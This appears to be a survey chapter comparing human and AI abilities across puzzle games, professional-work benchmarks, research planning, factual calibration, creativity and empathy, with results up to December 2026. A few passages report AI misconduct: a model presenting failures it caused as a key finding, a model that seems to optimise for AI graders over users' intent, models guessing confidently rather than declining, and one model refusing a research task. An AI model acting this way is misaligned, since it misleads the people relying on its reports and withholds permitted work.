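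As with ARC-AGI-2, the human score of 100% means only that at least two testers completed each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study in which 458 members of the public attended 90-minute sessions and had one attempt at each game. All ten people who tried the easiest public game finished it, but only two of 14 finished the hardest. Across the 25 public games, testers succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and the hidden games used to score AI systems are harder.

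No leading AI model scored above 0.5% at launch, but one scored 100% eight months later. The table combines scores from ARC Prize with December results that Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date in 2026 | System | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | — |
| 9 July | OpenAI GPT-5.6 | 7.8% | — |
| 24 July | Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
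| 2 September | OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Google Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it selects as it plays. The other setup preserves its reasoning from earlier moves and condenses it when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that this change allowed GPT-5.6 to solve all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Eight of 11 human testers had finished the game.

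The standard setup is useful for comparing companies' models under identical conditions, but preserving a model's reasoning makes a comparison with people fairer, because people remember what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize reported in September that GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning preserved, used fewer moves than the median tested human on 96% of levels. The model turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking what was happening.

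Researchers disagree about why earlier models did so badly. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the main limit was perception rather than planning, since models receive the grid as numbers and must work out what the objects are. ARC Prize had rejected that explanation in its technical paper. On one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with software that researchers had designed around a few of the public games, although it received the same kind of grid both times. On another game, it scored 0% either way. The 97.1% score shows that a model can succeed with this grid format, but the added software may have helped it interpret the grid as well as plan.

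The best AI systems now clearly outperform the typical tester on these games. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, but its run cost $18,817 for 55 hidden games, or about $340 each, while a tester received about $130 per session plus $5 for each game solved. Many smaller models still play poorly, including Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 2.8% in October.

Practice could explain part of the rise. ARC Prize believes that leading models had trained on many puzzles like those in its earlier tests, whether or not their developers intended it. Developers have also had since March to create similar games. The hidden games are deliberately different from the public ones, so such practice would help less, but it could still help.

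Engineering aimed at the benchmark helps. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open model, that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using one graphics processor for nine hours. The system tests guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves and records which guesses it has confirmed or ruled out.

Fitts's group listed improvising among human strengths in 1951. ARC-AGI-3 is one of the closest things to a test of improvising, and people no longer have a general advantage on it. However, the test is turn-based, so it doesn't measure improvising in real time, such as reacting to a spilled drink.

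### Learning from few examples

People usually need far less experience than AI systems to learn a skill from scratch. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to research cited by Margondai and colleagues, while language models train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Models trained on only as many words as a child encounters rarely match those trained on far more, even when they are designed to learn from limited data.

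The comparison is imperfect because children also see, touch and ask questions, and they are born with brains shaped by evolution. Language models, meanwhile, learn about contract law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages, which no 13-year-old has mastered.

It also measures only the first stage of learning. After training, a model can sometimes learn a new task from very little, as GPT-6 Astra did with the games. Robots have made less progress at this later stage, and the models in *LM-X* needed extra training for every task.

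People are still better at keeping what they learn. When developers train a model on one new task after another, it tends to lose earlier skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A person who works out a game on Monday will probably play it better on Tuesday, but a model that restarts without notes from its earlier session has to work out the rules again.

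## Practical judgement in open-ended work

*Practical judgement* means deciding what matters in a particular situation, which evidence to trust and when work is good enough. Players of an ARC-AGI-3 game aren't told its goal, but they learn immediately when they have completed a level. Most professional work provides no such signal. A market report, for example, can be free of errors and still not be what the client needed.

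It is too broad to test as a whole, but researchers can test parts of it. Suppose a manager asks an analyst why sales fell at a chain of shops. The analyst has to:

- choose what to work on, such as comparing regions before products
- use unstated context, such as the fact that the manager already knows two shops closed for repairs
- pick out the key finding, perhaps that nearly all of the fall came from one region
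- know what she doesn't know, for instance whether customers moved to a competitor
- know when the report is good enough to send.

Whether the company should then dismiss staff in that region is a value judgement, which better analysis can't settle by itself.

### Why tests of professional work disagree

OpenAI introduced the benchmark GDPval in September 2025. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote the tasks. Each task is to produce a specified piece of work, such as a legal brief, usually with the necessary files provided. Other professionals compare the AI system's version with a human professional's without knowing which is which. At launch, they rated the best model's work at least as good as the human's on 47.6% of tasks. Mercor's *OTS held out GDPval leaderboard* lists five later models that scored between 78.6% and 86.0% on the public tasks.

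The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. One project, described in Clark (2026), *Import AI 464*, was to re-create a client's engagement ring. The 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators decide whether a paying client would accept the AI system's work as at least equal to a paid professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, though Clark and The Decoder give 16.1%.

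For the third benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, researchers at UC Berkeley collected 1,490 assignments from more than 250 professionals in 55 industries. Each would take a person hours to weeks, and an assignment fails if any part is missing or incorrect. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, completed 26.2% of all the assignments and 8.6% of the hardest ones, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026).

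The results differ even for the same model:

| Model | GDPval, public tasks | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 15.8% | — |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 8.3% | — |
| GPT-5.5 | — | 6.3% | 26.2% |

One reason is that the tasks differ in how much judgement they leave to whoever does them. Whoever writes a GDPval task has already decided what the product should be and which files matter. A freelancer has to work out more of this from the client's brief, and then produce every part of the project.

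An agent's score also depends on whether the test gives partial credit. Suppose an assignment has ten requirements and an agent meets each one 87% of the time, independently of the others. Its average score would be 87% with partial credit, but about 25% if an assignment counts only when all ten requirements are met.

The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on its own regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. Yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it.

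In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer ones. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Again, no model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. These results also leave out some work that AI can already do. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step.

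The choice of occupations also affects the score. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. Their own benchmark leaves out government and real estate and concentrates on fields such as chip design and finance, where they expect the best models to be most valuable. This is a reasonable way to track leading models, but the scores are a weaker guide to how models perform in office work generally.

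Models may also score well on public tasks partly because they have trained on similar ones. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with expert-written data, extended GDPval with private tasks. All five models did worse on the extended version, scoring between 57.8% and 65.3%. Fable 5 had the lowest score of the five on the public tasks and the highest on the extended version. Harder tasks alone would probably have changed the ranking less, so some of the other models may have trained on material similar to the public tasks.

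### How errors compound

Errors accumulate over a long project. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and any uncorrected error ruins the result, it will complete a 20-step project only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To complete 90% of such projects, it would have to get about 99.5% of steps right.

Correcting errors improves these odds. An agent that notices and repairs half of its mistakes leaves an error at 2.5% of steps, which raises its success rate over 20 steps to 60%. If it repairs nine mistakes out of ten, the rate is about 90%. An agent writing software can find many of its mistakes by running tests, but an agent writing a market report has to notice for itself that an early assumption was wrong.

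METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated that OpenAI's o3 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take people about 110 minutes, and that the length of tasks AI systems could complete at that rate had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If a system were equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, the tasks it completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. The analysis described earlier found that they were about a quarter as long, which is fairly close.

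OpenAI's estimated success rates for its own research agents fall less steeply as tasks get longer. In October 2026, the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If the agents failed at a constant rate throughout a task, doubling its length would have cut 46% to about 21%. The agents may be correcting some of their errors, or researchers may give them long tasks only when they expect them to succeed.

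In March, the two rates had been 23% and 13%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone. The estimates also don't include a success rate for people doing the same work.

In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' success depended even more on the type of task than on its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. This is surprising, because code is usually easier to check than a judgement about whether something looks wrong. The coding tasks may be harder because the code has to fit a large existing system, with many requirements that aren't in the assignment.

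### Choosing what to work on

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that high-level planning remained a rare use of OpenAI's agents up to August 2026. But researchers may keep planning for themselves because they enjoy it or want control over it, so its rarity doesn't show that agents would do it badly.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly tested one part of planning, choosing experiments. It used eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. A person or a model acted as the researcher and described each experiment in words. A separate AI agent then wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the result, and the researcher chose the next one. This continued until the researcher had used 40 hours of computing on one processor or 120 hours had passed. Every researcher worked with the same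 agent, so programming skill had little effect on the comparison.

The human baseline came from 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt at each problem and compared how much computing the person and the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert used 40 hours of computing and the model 20, the model was twice as efficient.

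Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts. This estimate is based on only seven problems, because the model refused the eighth, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37, but the model is more efficient even at the low end. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results doubled only about every 15 months.

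This is strong evidence that people no longer have a clear advantage at designing experiments when the problem is fixed and a score shows whether an attempt worked. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried hiding the scoring rule on four problems. The efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few problems, the fall could be due to chance. The experts also didn't attempt this harder version, and hiding the rule might have slowed them just as much.

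Several researchers have found that AI agents mostly reuse old ideas. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked six agents to design AI methods for six tasks, such as recognising bird species in photographs. Each agent did every task twice, once with human research papers and code and once without. In 10 of the 72 cases, an agent matched or beat the best published human result, but eight of those were on a single task, classifying emotions in text. Yang and colleagues also broke each method down into its main components. The framework they had built from human methods could describe 96.8% of the agents' methods, and nearly half of the agents' methods matched an existing human one exactly.

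The human baseline was demanding. Each agent had 24 hours and ten submissions per attempt, while the human results were the best of 327 that researchers had published over several years. Newer models had also surpassed the tested ones by late 2026, although Hong found in November that the latest models still reused existing ideas in Epoch's research tasks.

Human experts also reuse ideas, so reuse doesn't clearly separate AI systems from people. Jaffe and Sherburn classified the final submissions of both experts and models. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed one of the parts. Neither group produced anything classified as a new invention. Combining known parts is probably the sensible choice when the problem is fixed and computing is limited to 40 hours.

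Skill at choosing research problems is much harder to test, because nobody knows for years whether a research direction was good. Anthropic instead measured how often models agree with experienced researchers. Its TASTE benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model must pick the one researchers preferred in each pair. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with those preferences about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

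A reader of the LessWrong announcement *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers had discussed and revised their ratings, while the models could not. Anthropic's team confirmed this and added that the researchers had agreed no better than chance before the discussion. The human lead therefore partly reflects how well people agree with each other after a discussion, which may not be the same as choosing better research.

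### Using context that nobody wrote down

New employees learn a lot that isn't in their instructions. They read old reports, hear what the boss complains about and have their own work sent back. An AI system usually starts without this background, so a fair test of judgement has to give it the same material as the person.

In one of Epoch's tasks, a model had to design a graphic after seeing many examples of Epoch's style. According to Hong and colleagues, Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a cluttered graph, while a human designer produced a clean, simple chart. The model had to infer from the examples how much to leave out. This is only one graphic, and a designer who worked at Epoch had probably absorbed more of its style than the examples conveyed. Still, Hong and colleagues found more generally that models did worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples than on clearly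 defined work such as data analysis.

Models also miss written instructions. HANDBOOK.md, a benchmark in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* pages, tests whether agents follow company policies during long tasks with several software tools. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 52.3%. A human score would help in interpreting this result, since employees also break company policies.

Newer models are not always better at working out what someone wants. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty telling what the user wanted, a fault he thought AI models no longer had. His evidence is his own impression and other users' comments, which is weaker than a controlled test but fits the model's results at Epoch. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index of benchmark scores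 but scored 17 points lower on Epoch's real work.

### Picking out the key finding

In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the length limit for their responses too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Even if all the calculations were correct, this conclusion was wrong because the length limit caused the failures. In November, Hong found that newer models still struggled to pick out the key findings in research.

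TasteVal reports a similar weakness in AI, despite AI's good results. Training a model twice by the same method gives slightly different scores, so a small improvement may be luck. The most successful experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was luck.

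Suppose repeated runs of one method typically differ from their average score by 0.4 points (the standard deviation), and a researcher tries ten variations that are equally good. The best of the ten will score about 0.6 points above the average by chance. A researcher who reports that variation as a discovery and builds the next ten experiments on it can spend days on an improvement that doesn't exist.

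Jaffe and Sherburn found this difference by reading transcripts, so they can't say how much it hurt the models' performance. It evidently didn't stop Opus 5.5 from overtaking the experts on efficiency. A researcher can safely follow some false leads when a score on fresh data will eventually expose them. But someone writing a report for a manager may never find out that the main conclusion was due to chance.

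### Knowing what one doesn't know

Someone who doesn't know an answer can say so or guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often AI models guess, using difficult factual questions. It takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The firm calls this the "hallucination rate". In an invented example with 100 questions:

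| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 24 | 16 | 24 ÷ 40 = 60% |
| Model B | 40 | 3 | 57 | 3 ÷ 60 = 5% |

Model A answers more questions correctly, but 29% of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with 7% of Model B's. The better choice depends on whether the user can check the answers. The guessing rate also has to be read together with accuracy, because a useless model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%.

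Leading models differ widely on this measure. In tests that Artificial Analysis published in October and November 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The claim that "AI doesn't know its own limits" would therefore be fair for only some of these models.

Older models hardly ever declined to answer. On SimpleQA, a different test of factual questions, OpenAI reported that o3 was right 49% of the time and wrong 51%, so it declined almost none. The earlier o1 was right 47% of the time and wrong 44%, so it declined about 9%. By Artificial Analysis's formula, o1's guessing rate would be 83% and o3's close to 100%.

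Common ways of scoring tests encourage guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns none, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Developers who train or select models with the first kind of scoring are likely to get models that guess.

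Artificial Analysis compares models only with one another, so its figures can't show whether people do better. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found in 1977 that people were consistently overconfident in their answers to general-knowledge questions and were willing to bet money on them. But participants had to answer every question, so the experiments don't give a guessing rate to compare with 4% or 59%. Professionals can also misjudge their limits in their own field, as most of the bail judges did when they overruled an algorithm.

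### Knowing when work is good enough

Hong found that models relied on their first attempts in Epoch's research tasks and preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference makes the reliance on first attempts harder to fix, because asking a model to review its draft won't help much if it can't tell which version is better.

Models keep improving their work when they have a reliable score. In TasteVal, 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts produced a better solution in the last quarter of the computing time, compared with 21% for the older GPT-5. Older models often settled on their first workable solution and only adjusted its settings. The researcher in TasteVal could see after each experiment whether a solution had improved. Epoch's tasks gave the models no comparable signal, so they had to set their own standard.

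A score can also lead a model to work to the wrong standard. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. By contrast, Jaffe and Sherburn designed their tasks and instructions to discourage cheating, and found none in the final submissions of four leading models.

The best models' remaining weaknesses are becoming harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers the model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He thinks it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that simple errors and invented facts are no longer the main reason.

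On the evidence up to December 2026, people are still better than AI systems at picking out the key finding and recognising when work is finished, at least where no score exists to guide them. They also tend to use unstated context better, partly because they have more of it. The evidence that they are better at choosing research problems is thin, and nobody has properly compared how well people and models judge the limits of their own knowledge. Even experts no longer have an advantage in designing experiments for a fixed problem with a clear score.

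## Originality and empathy

The AILit Framework lists creativity and empathy among distinctly human abilities. Researchers usually measure them by asking people to rate an output, such as a business idea or a message to someone in distress. These ratings measure how good the output is, but not whether a thousand other users got much the same idea or whether anyone cared about the person in distress.

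### Measuring originality

An idea's *novelty* is how unusual it is, and its *usefulness* is how well it would serve its purpose. Psychologists generally require both for creativity. Plugging a leaking roof with jam, for example, is novel but useless. *Diversity* is how much the ideas in a pool differ from one another. If ten people each propose turning an empty shop into a repair café, every proposal may be novel and useful, but the pool contains only one idea.

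The classic test of originality is the alternate uses task. Participants have a few minutes to list as many original uses as they can for a common object, such as a brick. "Build a wall" would score low and "grind it up for red paint" higher. People rate the answers, or software estimates how far apart they are in meaning. The task needs no expertise, so it is easy to run with hundreds of people, but it leaves out most of what a novelist or an engineer does.

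A rare answer might also come from memory. Someone may have read about brick-dust paint, and a language model has been trained on far more text than any person has read. The new mathematical proofs of 2026 are better evidence of originality in this respect, because nobody had published them before.

### Two experiments that seem to disagree

*AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of AI agents with pairs of people. Each pair wrote one solution of 50 to 100 words to each of three problems: improving the food in a staff cafeteria, dealing with disruptive staff parties and getting society to save water. In one AI setup, one agent proposed a solution and the other criticised it and scored its creativity out of 10. They repeated this until the score reached 10, which took about four rounds. In another setup, both agents proposed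 and criticised solutions.

Three trained judges rated all 1,212 solutions. They found the AI pairs' solutions more creative and novel than the human pairs' on every problem. A single AI agent that answered only once also beat the human pairs on the two workplace problems, but not on the one about saving water. Results for usefulness were mixed, and the AI pairs did no better than people on one workplace problem.

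The human baseline was 102 pairs from a UK university's pool of volunteers, who took part in December 2023 for £7 each. They had 40 minutes for the whole session and no particular expertise in cafeterias or water. Working in pairs may also have held them back, because people in groups often keep odd ideas to themselves or leave the work to others. Luan and colleagues didn't test people working alone.

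In *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, Clin Lai, Roger Beaty and colleagues reached a result more favourable to people. They compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Partners took turns listing uses for objects and writing short stories. According to McAuliffe's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with Lai and Beaty, the human–AI pairs listed about 12 uses for each object, compared with 10 for the human pairs. But the AI used about 13 words per idea, while people used about three.

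The human–AI pairs at first looked more original than the human pairs, but the difference disappeared once the researchers corrected for length. The human pairs' ideas differed more from one another, increasingly so as the session went on. People's contributions were less varied when their partner was an AI.

| | Luan and colleagues | Lai, Beaty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with human pairs | Pairs of AI agents, and single agents | One person with an AI partner |
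| Output | One worked-out solution per problem | Many short ideas, and stories |
| Length | 50 to 100 words for everyone | AI's ideas about four times as long |
| Main result | Judges rated AI pairs' solutions as more creative | Human pairs' ideas were more diverse |

Both results can be true because a system that produces good ideas by itself may still work poorly with people. Lai suspects that participants were less engaged when they worked with the AI. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How human-AI interaction becomes more creative* (2025) reports that people and AI didn't become more creative together over repeated rounds unless people had instructions on how to develop ideas jointly.

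The measures also differed. Luan and colleagues rated each solution separately and didn't measure how similar the solutions from each AI setup were to one another, so many variations on one clever idea could in principle each have received a high rating.

A third experiment supports this explanation. *Two-player Alternate Uses Test* (2026) collected 1,923 ideas and found that people were about as original with a GPT-4 partner as with a human one when both had the same time. This agrees with Lai and Beaty's length-corrected result. The clearest advantage of human pairs in their experiment was therefore the diversity of ideas, not the originality of a typical idea.

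### Good ideas that resemble each other

*Homogenisation* means that people's outputs become more alike, which can happen even while each person's work improves. Suppose a council asks 100 residents how to use an empty building. Without AI, they propose 60 different ideas, each with a 2% chance of being outstanding, so the chance of at least one outstanding idea is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. With AI, each idea is twice as likely to be outstanding, but they propose only 12 different ones, so the chance falls to 1 − 0.96¹², or about 39%.

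In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) measured homogenisation among 644 writers, about half of them native English speakers. Each wrote four metaphors in English, for a boring class, disgusting food, a terrible film and a messy room. One group worked without AI. Another saw five metaphors from GPT-4o before writing, and could use or ignore them. A third wrote their own metaphors, and GPT-4o then suggested explanations of why each one fitted.

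Software compared each metaphor with the average of all the others that the same group had written on the same topic. A higher figure means that the metaphors were more alike:

| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI suggested explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Metaphors became more alike when AI supplied the ideas, but their similarity hardly changed when people came up with their own. For native speakers, similarity rose by 0.036, which was more than the gap between native and non-native speakers working without AI. When AI helped with explanations, the metaphors stayed varied, but the full answers became more alike in style.

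The AI's ideas still helped individual writers. A separate panel of 351 people, who weren't told that AI was involved, rated the metaphors on scales from 0 to 100. AI ideas raised native speakers' scores for novelty and surprise by almost five points, and both groups' scores for aptness and explanation by three or four. The weakest metaphors gained most. Native speakers' novelty scores rose by 7.5 points near the bottom of the range and by 4.5 near the top.

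Dong and Yakura also had three language models imitate each writer, using details such as age, education and first language. The most varied model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced only about 75% as much diversity as people working without AI. Increasing the randomness of GPT-4o mini's word choices made its metaphors more varied, but at the highest setting about one word in seven was gibberish.

The evidence that different AI models all give the same answers is weaker than it first appeared. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues described an "Artificial Hivemind" of models converging on similar responses. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models compared it to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the paper's 12 topics, and Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for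 comparison, so people might often choose a river too. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the models' answers more varied.

### Tests of emotional intelligence

Empathy has at least three parts: understanding what someone feels, sharing the feeling, and caring enough to want to help. Emotional intelligence tests mainly cover understanding. In a typical question, a colleague bursts into tears while telling you he has lost his job, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. The options include listening until he calms down, cancelling the meeting, and promising to talk another day.

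In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models five emotional intelligence tests. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies. Every model beat the human average on every test.

Most of those people were students in their early twenties, and none of the samples consisted of counsellors or nurses. On one test about handling negative emotions, students averaged 52% and the models 78%. Schlegel and colleagues gave a shorter version to 90 British and American adults, who averaged 69%. The shorter version may be easier, but the gap might also have been smaller with a different comparison group.

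The models could have seen some of the questions in training, since three of the five tests are available in full online. Memorization is less likely to explain their 86% on a test with copyrighted questions, where people averaged 56%. The answer keys come from experts or psychological theories, so a high score means agreeing with them about what people feel and what helps. It doesn't show whether the test-taker would act on that knowledge.

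### The same words with a different label

AI usually does well when people compare written replies without knowing the source. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* cites a review of healthcare studies in which the pooled results of 13 comparisons favoured AI on perceived empathy. Most comparisons used only text, and the raters were often standing in for patients.

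How empathic people find a reply depends partly on who they think wrote it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants, who described an emotional situation and received a reply written by AI. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply, and those participants rated it as more empathic and supportive. The difference was largest for replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. Participants also gave lower ratings when they suspected that the supposed human had used AI.

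*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* tested how an answer's wording and its stated source each affect how empathic it seems, using answers to questions on an online medical forum. Participants rated a chatbot's answers as more empathic than physicians' answers, regardless of who they believed had written them. They also rated answers higher when they believed a physician had written them, so chatbot answers presented as a physician's received the highest ratings.

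*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which participants chose whether a person or an AI would reply, with every reply truthfully labelled. On average, participants chose a person 57% to 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI replies as more empathic and felt more heard when they received them.

The size of AI's lead depended on who wrote the human replies. AI led by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale when student research assistants wrote them, but by only 0.18 when the replies were selected for quality, including some written by trained crisis responders. In the last study, where participants described situations from their own lives and online volunteers wrote the human replies, AI led by 0.26 points. All the human writers were strangers, so these results can't show how AI would compare with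 a friend who knows the person and their history.

### Effects on loneliness and mental health

People can like a message but be no better off a month later. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-term university students were randomly assigned to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text another new student they didn't know, chat with a bot designed as an ideal supportive friend, or write a one-sentence diary entry.

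Students in one study texted a person, talked to a chatbot or kept a diary. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did and left students in a less negative mood than the diary did, but it was no better than the diary at reducing loneliness.

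In a much larger experiment, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and ate more dinners alone.

Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026) reports on an experiment with 12,365 participants, in which those in the AI group found the conversations pleasant. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that talking to an AI may sometimes prolong brooding and make people slightly less likely to call someone or go out. The participants talked to AI because researchers asked them to, so people who seek out a chatbot may respond differently.

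Other results are more favourable to AI. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* describes experiments in which AI companions, including a caring chatbot built on the older GPT-3, eased loneliness as much as human interaction did. Nearly 1,000 older adults in a New York pilot programme also reported less loneliness, though a pilot is weaker evidence than a large randomised trial. Elizabeth Dunn, the UBC trial's senior researcher, thinks chatbots could be more valuable to isolated people than to students, who have many chances to meet others.

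The effect of chatbots on mental health depends on the condition. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports significant improvement among 106 people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used Therabot, a generative AI chatbot. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* pooled ten trials with 1,301 participants and found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.4 standard deviations, so the average user ended up less depressed than about 66% of the control group. It found no significant effect on anxiety in eight trials.

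It is also unclear how much a specialised chatbot adds. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no treatment. The trial found no significant differences between the groups in depression or anxiety, but it was small and could have missed a modest benefit. Doing better than a control group also doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as a therapist.

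### Does care require someone who cares?

The psychologist Anat Perry, who later worked with Rubin on the labelling studies, argued in 2023 that AI will never convey the essence of human empathy. Arguments of this kind can be set out in steps:

1. Part of what people want from empathy is for someone to share their feelings and care what happens to them.
2. Effort is a sign of this care, because people have limited time and attention and don't spend them on everyone.
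3. An AI system has no feelings to share and no real wish to help, and its replies cost it no effort.
4. An AI reply therefore can't provide this part of empathy, however good its wording.

Some critics add that an AI reply deceives people if it seems to offer such care.

Rubin and colleagues' results support the claim about what people want, because the label made a difference that wording alone can't explain, especially for replies about feeling and care. The evidence on effort is mixed. Wenger and colleagues found that people felt more heard when a reply seemed to have taken effort, but they thought the AI replies had taken more effort than the human ones. Ratings can't test whether AI systems have feelings, though both sides of this debate generally assume that they don't.

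Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron and others reply that empathy should be judged by its effect on the recipient, so a message that comforts someone has succeeded. An AI system can also provide such messages at any hour without getting tired or avoiding painful subjects. These researchers accept that AI empathy lacks something, but deny that this makes the comfort worthless. Many recipients seem to agree. Wenger and colleagues' participants chose empathy from the AI about four times in ten, even though they knew its source.

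The charge that AI deceives people is also weaker when its replies are truthfully labeled. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites an experiment in which people felt equally heard by AI and by other people when every reply was correctly labeled. The charge is much stronger against a chatbot that poses as a doctor or tells a user that it shares their grief.

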